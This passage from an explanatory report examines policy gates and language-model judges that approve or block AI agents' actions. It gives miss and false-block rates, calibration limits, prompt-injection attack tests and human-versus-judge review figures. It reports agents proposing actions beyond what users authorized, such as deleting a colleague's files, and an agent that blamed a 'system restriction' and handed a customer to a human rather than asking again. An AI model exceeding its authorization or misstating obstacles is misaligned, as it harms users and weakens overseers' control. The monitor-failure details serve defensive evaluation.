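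Agents also differ in how they react when a gate blocks them. Hong and colleagues found in their recordings that error messages often helped, because the agent could see which rule it had broken and tried again with a permitted action. In one of Yu and colleagues' recordings, however, a customer had confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. The gate requires a new confirmation for every attempt, so it blocked the second attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and passed the customer to a human.

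The benchmark's scoring understates the gate's benefit because it counts runs with violations as successes. In retail, 52 of the 239 successful runs without a gate included a violation. If only runs without violations count, the gate raises the success rate from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain depends on the strict reading of the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the success rate without a gate is already 47.1%.

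Speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid these gates. NOMOS takes a few microseconds per decision, and FORGE typically takes less than a millisecond on the customer-service tasks. FORGE lengthened those tasks by less than 7%, and part of that increase came from the extra steps agents need after a refusal.

### Older models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Yu and colleagues used two fairly small open models, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Shi and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, which is two major versions behind OpenAI's current models. Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests used the most capable models in these studies (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), but each model's developer has since released a new major version.

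Without a gate, current models probably have a violation rate far below the 66% that Yu and colleagues measured, given how much the rate fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A gate would then prevent fewer violations, but it could still be worthwhile for a company with many transactions. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of runs, a company with 10,000 runs a month would have about 100 violations in that time.

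A better model may also work better within the rules, for example by asking for a missing confirmation instead of giving up. But it can't make a badly chosen rule less strict. A gate that rejects any link the user hasn't named will reject Bob's article whichever model requests it.

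## Using a language model to judge vague terms

The gates in these experiments enforce only rules that ordinary program logic can apply, which excludes about a quarter of the requirements Hong and colleagues examined and most of rule 6. A company could give such excluded rules to a model judge, a language model that decides whether an action meets a rule. For example, the purchasing company might forbid personal data in emails to suppliers. No list of patterns covers every way of writing about a person, but a language model can recognise "our buyer is on sick leave until June" as information about someone's health.

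### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically returns a score, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose the sick-leave email scores 60 out of 100, and a harmless email ordering "two Martin lamps" scores 65 because Martin looks like a person's name. Any threshold that blocks the sick-leave email also blocks the lamp order. Raising the threshold generally reduces false blocks but causes more misses.

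Small error rates add up over a long task. If a share q of the agent's proposals break the rule and the judge misses a share β of those, Ray gives the chance of at least one miss in H independent steps as

1 − (1 − qβ)<sup>H</sup>

If 10% of proposals contain violations and the judge misses 5% of them, qβ is 0.005. The chance of at least one miss is then about 9.5% over 20 steps and 39% over 100. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is unlikely in practice. If the judge consistently misses one kind of violation, its misses will cluster in the runs where that kind occurs, so fewer runs will contain a miss but some will contain several.

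False blocks become more likely as the number of rules grows, just as they do with more steps. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 "decision models", which answer fixed questions with probabilities and don't generate text. Each model checked synthetic tool calls against 23 rules, such as one about permanently deleting data. When each rule was written as one sentence, the eight best models raised a false alarm in 1.2–2.7% of individual checks. But a single false alarm interrupts the agent, so these models interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions.

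### What 23 judges could tell apart

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 texts from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in a document. Each judge was rated by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attacker's goal higher than a randomly chosen request, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the larger models weren't consistently better. Part of the error comes from missing context, because the judges saw only the text and some of the attackers' goals look harmless if you don't know who wrote them.

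Ray then chose thresholds with a method meant to keep the miss rate below a set limit. The method places the threshold at one of the scores that known violations received. The strictest such threshold is the lowest of those scores. If there are n known violations, a new one is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so the chance that it scores below them all is

1 / (n + 1)

Ray used half of the 35 violations to set the threshold and the other half to test it. With only 17 or 18 violations to set the threshold, the method could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%, without blocking every request. At a limit of 5%, it therefore blocked everything for all 23 judges. Guaranteeing that limit without blocking everything requires at least 19 violations in the half that sets the threshold, and even then the method might block a great deal. At a limit of 10%, a judge based on Gemma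 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

Longer tasks require more calibration data. To keep the chance of a miss below 5% over 20 steps, the simplest version of the method divides the limit by 20, which leaves 0.25% per step and requires at least 399 known violations. Few companies will have that many examples of an agent breaking one rule. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but it requires recordings of whole runs that contain violations.

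### What the agent does after a block

Ray also tested gates on a running agent, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The agent worked through 949 cases with malicious instructions hidden in what it read. The judges were Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, set to different thresholds.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
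| 7B judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped nearly all the attacks, mostly because it blocked nearly all calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the judge blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Scores on recorded actions can't predict results like these, because a block changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one system stops and the other proposes another violation. The second needs more blocks to stay safe, but nothing in the recordings or the judges' scores distinguishes the two.

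When Ray reran 389 of the cases in pairs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to the gate pushing the agent onto a different path. Some may be chance, since the number of successful attacks without any gate also changed from 45 to 38 between the two sets of runs. The example of the two systems doesn't depend on these cases, and a company should test a gate with the agent running either way.

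### Stronger models and clearer rules

The judges in those live tests were small, although the panel of 23 included a few leading models from 2025. Developers of coding agents now use much stronger models to approve or block commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage judge. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged.

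*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too. In live runs, the three judges approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

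The table compares two versions of each check. The studies used different test cases, so only rows for the same judge are comparable.

| Judge | Version | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, as tested by Anthropic | First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| | Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| Jev 1.14, as tested by Beno | One-sentence rules | 10.7% | 30.6% |
| | Rules with examples and counterexamples | 1.8% | 4.8% |
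| Three coding agents, as tested by Yang and colleagues | The user's original request | 67–92% | 10–42% |
| | A request that states the limits | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Anthropic's second stage reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The other two changes reduce both kinds because they tell the judge what the rule covers. Beno's test cases include lookalikes, such as a trial run of a deletion or a deletion command quoted in a note, and a one-sentence rule leaves the model to guess how to treat them. (Beno's company makes a policy engine of this kind, but the gains also appeared on scenarios written after the first tests.) The purchasing company could likewise tell its judge that personal data includes information about someone's health but not product names.

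Many of the misses Yang and colleagues count occurred because the judge had not been given the relevant rule. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that neither the request nor the tools' output had mentioned. A stronger model would lack that information too. Replacing the judge with a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on 224 ordinary actions rose from 23 to 134.

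The added limits came from the same answer key as the labels, so the lower rates measure how well the judges apply a fully stated rule. One of the limits permits deleting only files that are in the development area, belong to Alex and are part of the login component. Ordinary code could check all three conditions, so stating the limits may remove the need for a judge.

Consent is harder to reduce to conditions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, but Anthropic had tried rewording the judge's instructions and found that every change did more harm than good.

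### Narrow questions and a fixed formula

*JevAct*, a gate presented in *Think Before You Act* (2026), breaks a policy into questions that are easier to answer. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the written policy into yes/no questions for each tool, a formula that combines the answers, and code for anything that needs arithmetic or dates. For cancelling a flight, the formula is roughly:

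allowed = right booking ∧ no flight taken yet ∧ a ground for cancelling applies ∧ customer asked ∧ customer confirmed

When the agent proposes a cancellation, a decision model called Kev reads the conversation and answers the questions. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so the gate objects only when Kev is confident. The agent then receives the failed questions and can revise its proposal.

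The researchers tested this with eleven models as the agent, on airline and telecom customer service and on a set of general tool-use tasks. In telecom, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5's share rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. On the airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

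Ordinary code accounted for much of the improvement. In a single trial of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, success was 50% without the gate, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. On 260 labelled calls, Kev's answers caught 32 of the 101 bad ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 good ones. No judge could have caught 42 of the bad calls with these questions, because those calls violated nothing the questions asked about. The questions covered the airline's policy but not everything the customer had asked for.

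Kev cost an estimated 0.15 to 0.17 cents per airline task, about a thirteenth of what GPT-4.1 cost in the same role, and the agents did about as well with either. At that price, a company could check every email its agent sends. But *JevAct* allows only two revisions of a proposed change to the records, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. Its checks are therefore only advisory, because an agent that keeps trying can break any of the rules on its third try.

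### Checking many criteria at once

An agent may be subject to hundreds of written rules, and checking each one separately with a large model is slow. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, trained a small model, the VFM, to check them together. It processes the conversation once and then evaluates each criterion in a separate branch with no access to the others, so adding a criterion never changes the verdict on another. Each verdict is "yes", "no" or "not applicable". On one data-centre graphics processor, the 4-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 criteria against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in 1.8 seconds.

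| Test set | VFM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations, criteria from three regulations | 88.8% correct | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
| Invented conversations in two new fields, with criteria from two further regulations added | 77.7% correct | GPT-5.4: 75.5% |
| 50 real calls about insurance benefits | 86.5% correct | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
| 543 conversations, each with about 14 rules | F1 of 0.885 | Gemma 4 26B: 0.922 |

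F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The first comparison favours the VFM because it had trained on similar examples and could learn when the researchers considered a rule applicable, while GPT-5.4 had to infer this from the question. On the last test set, using both models gave the best F1, 0.946. The VFM picked the three rules most likely to have been broken, and Gemma examined only those.

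On the real insurance calls, which are the most informative test, even the best trained models approved about 20% of the violations. Pitis and colleagues conclude that models like theirs are better suited to monitoring and escalation than to enforcing policies on their own.

They also limit the criteria to questions that a human auditor could answer from the record alone, which rules out "Is the agent fair to suppliers?" The purchasing company could ask narrower questions, such as whether the agent gave every supplier the same deadline, or whether it told one supplier another's price. A judge can answer those, but someone still has to decide that meeting these criteria counts as fairness.

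### Does a verdict count as enforcement?

Ray's theorems about gates assume correct answers to every yes/no condition. If a language model judge supplies the answers, the gate can still guarantee that no email goes out unless the judge has passed it, but not that no email contains personal data. The same problem arises when someone has wrongly marked a vendor as approved, but a clerk can correct that entry permanently.

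A judge may also fail Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that auditors can reproduce each decision. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Switching to a different judge can also change verdicts. When Yu and colleagues had a stronger model re-judge 620 customer-service runs, 19 results (3.1%) changed. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the same model version, but suppliers withdraw old models, and one model in Beno's study became unavailable before the study ended. An auditor may therefore be unable to run the judge again, so the log should record the judge's input, score and version.

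People aren't fully consistent either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed on whether an agent had complied with its policy only 65–74% of the time, and none of the automatic evaluators did better than a program that always answered "compliant". Agreement was higher for the VFM's narrower criteria, with pairs of annotators agreeing 87–92% of the time on whether a criterion was satisfied. Most of the remaining disputes with the official labels went away once the annotators were told when each regulation applies. So a judge's inconsistency is sometimes a sign that the rule itself is indeterminate, which a better model won't fix.

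A supplier or employee who wants to contest a block needs to know the reason for it. *JevAct*'s design is better for this than a single overall score, because they can check a failed question such as "Did the customer confirm?" against the record, while a probability alone doesn't give them a specific claim to dispute. Appeals should go to someone other than the judge that made the decision, but *JevAct* only lets the agent submit the call again.

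### When to ask a person

One approach is to escalate the cases in which the judge has low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) accepted a cheap decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a slower reasoning model. On 1,610 comparisons, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. A company could likewise send low-confidence cases to a manager, but this works only if the judge has low confidence when it is wrong. The VFM had high confidence in most of its mistaken approvals of insurance violations, so few of them would have reached a manager.

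It is safer to also consider how much harm a mistake would do. Claude Code's judge never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Repeated blocks are also a useful signal, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session.

A written rule about when to ask also helps. In one experiment, *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models a standing policy listing which actions needed approval, and the models acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases.

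But human reviewers may do worse than the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the model judge stopped 89% of the same commands. This may overstate the gap, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic sells the product. The testers' rate also fell as they saw more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. The purchasing company's managers would probably catch more if they reviewed a few important decisions, such as dropping a supplier, and left the individual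 emails to the judge.
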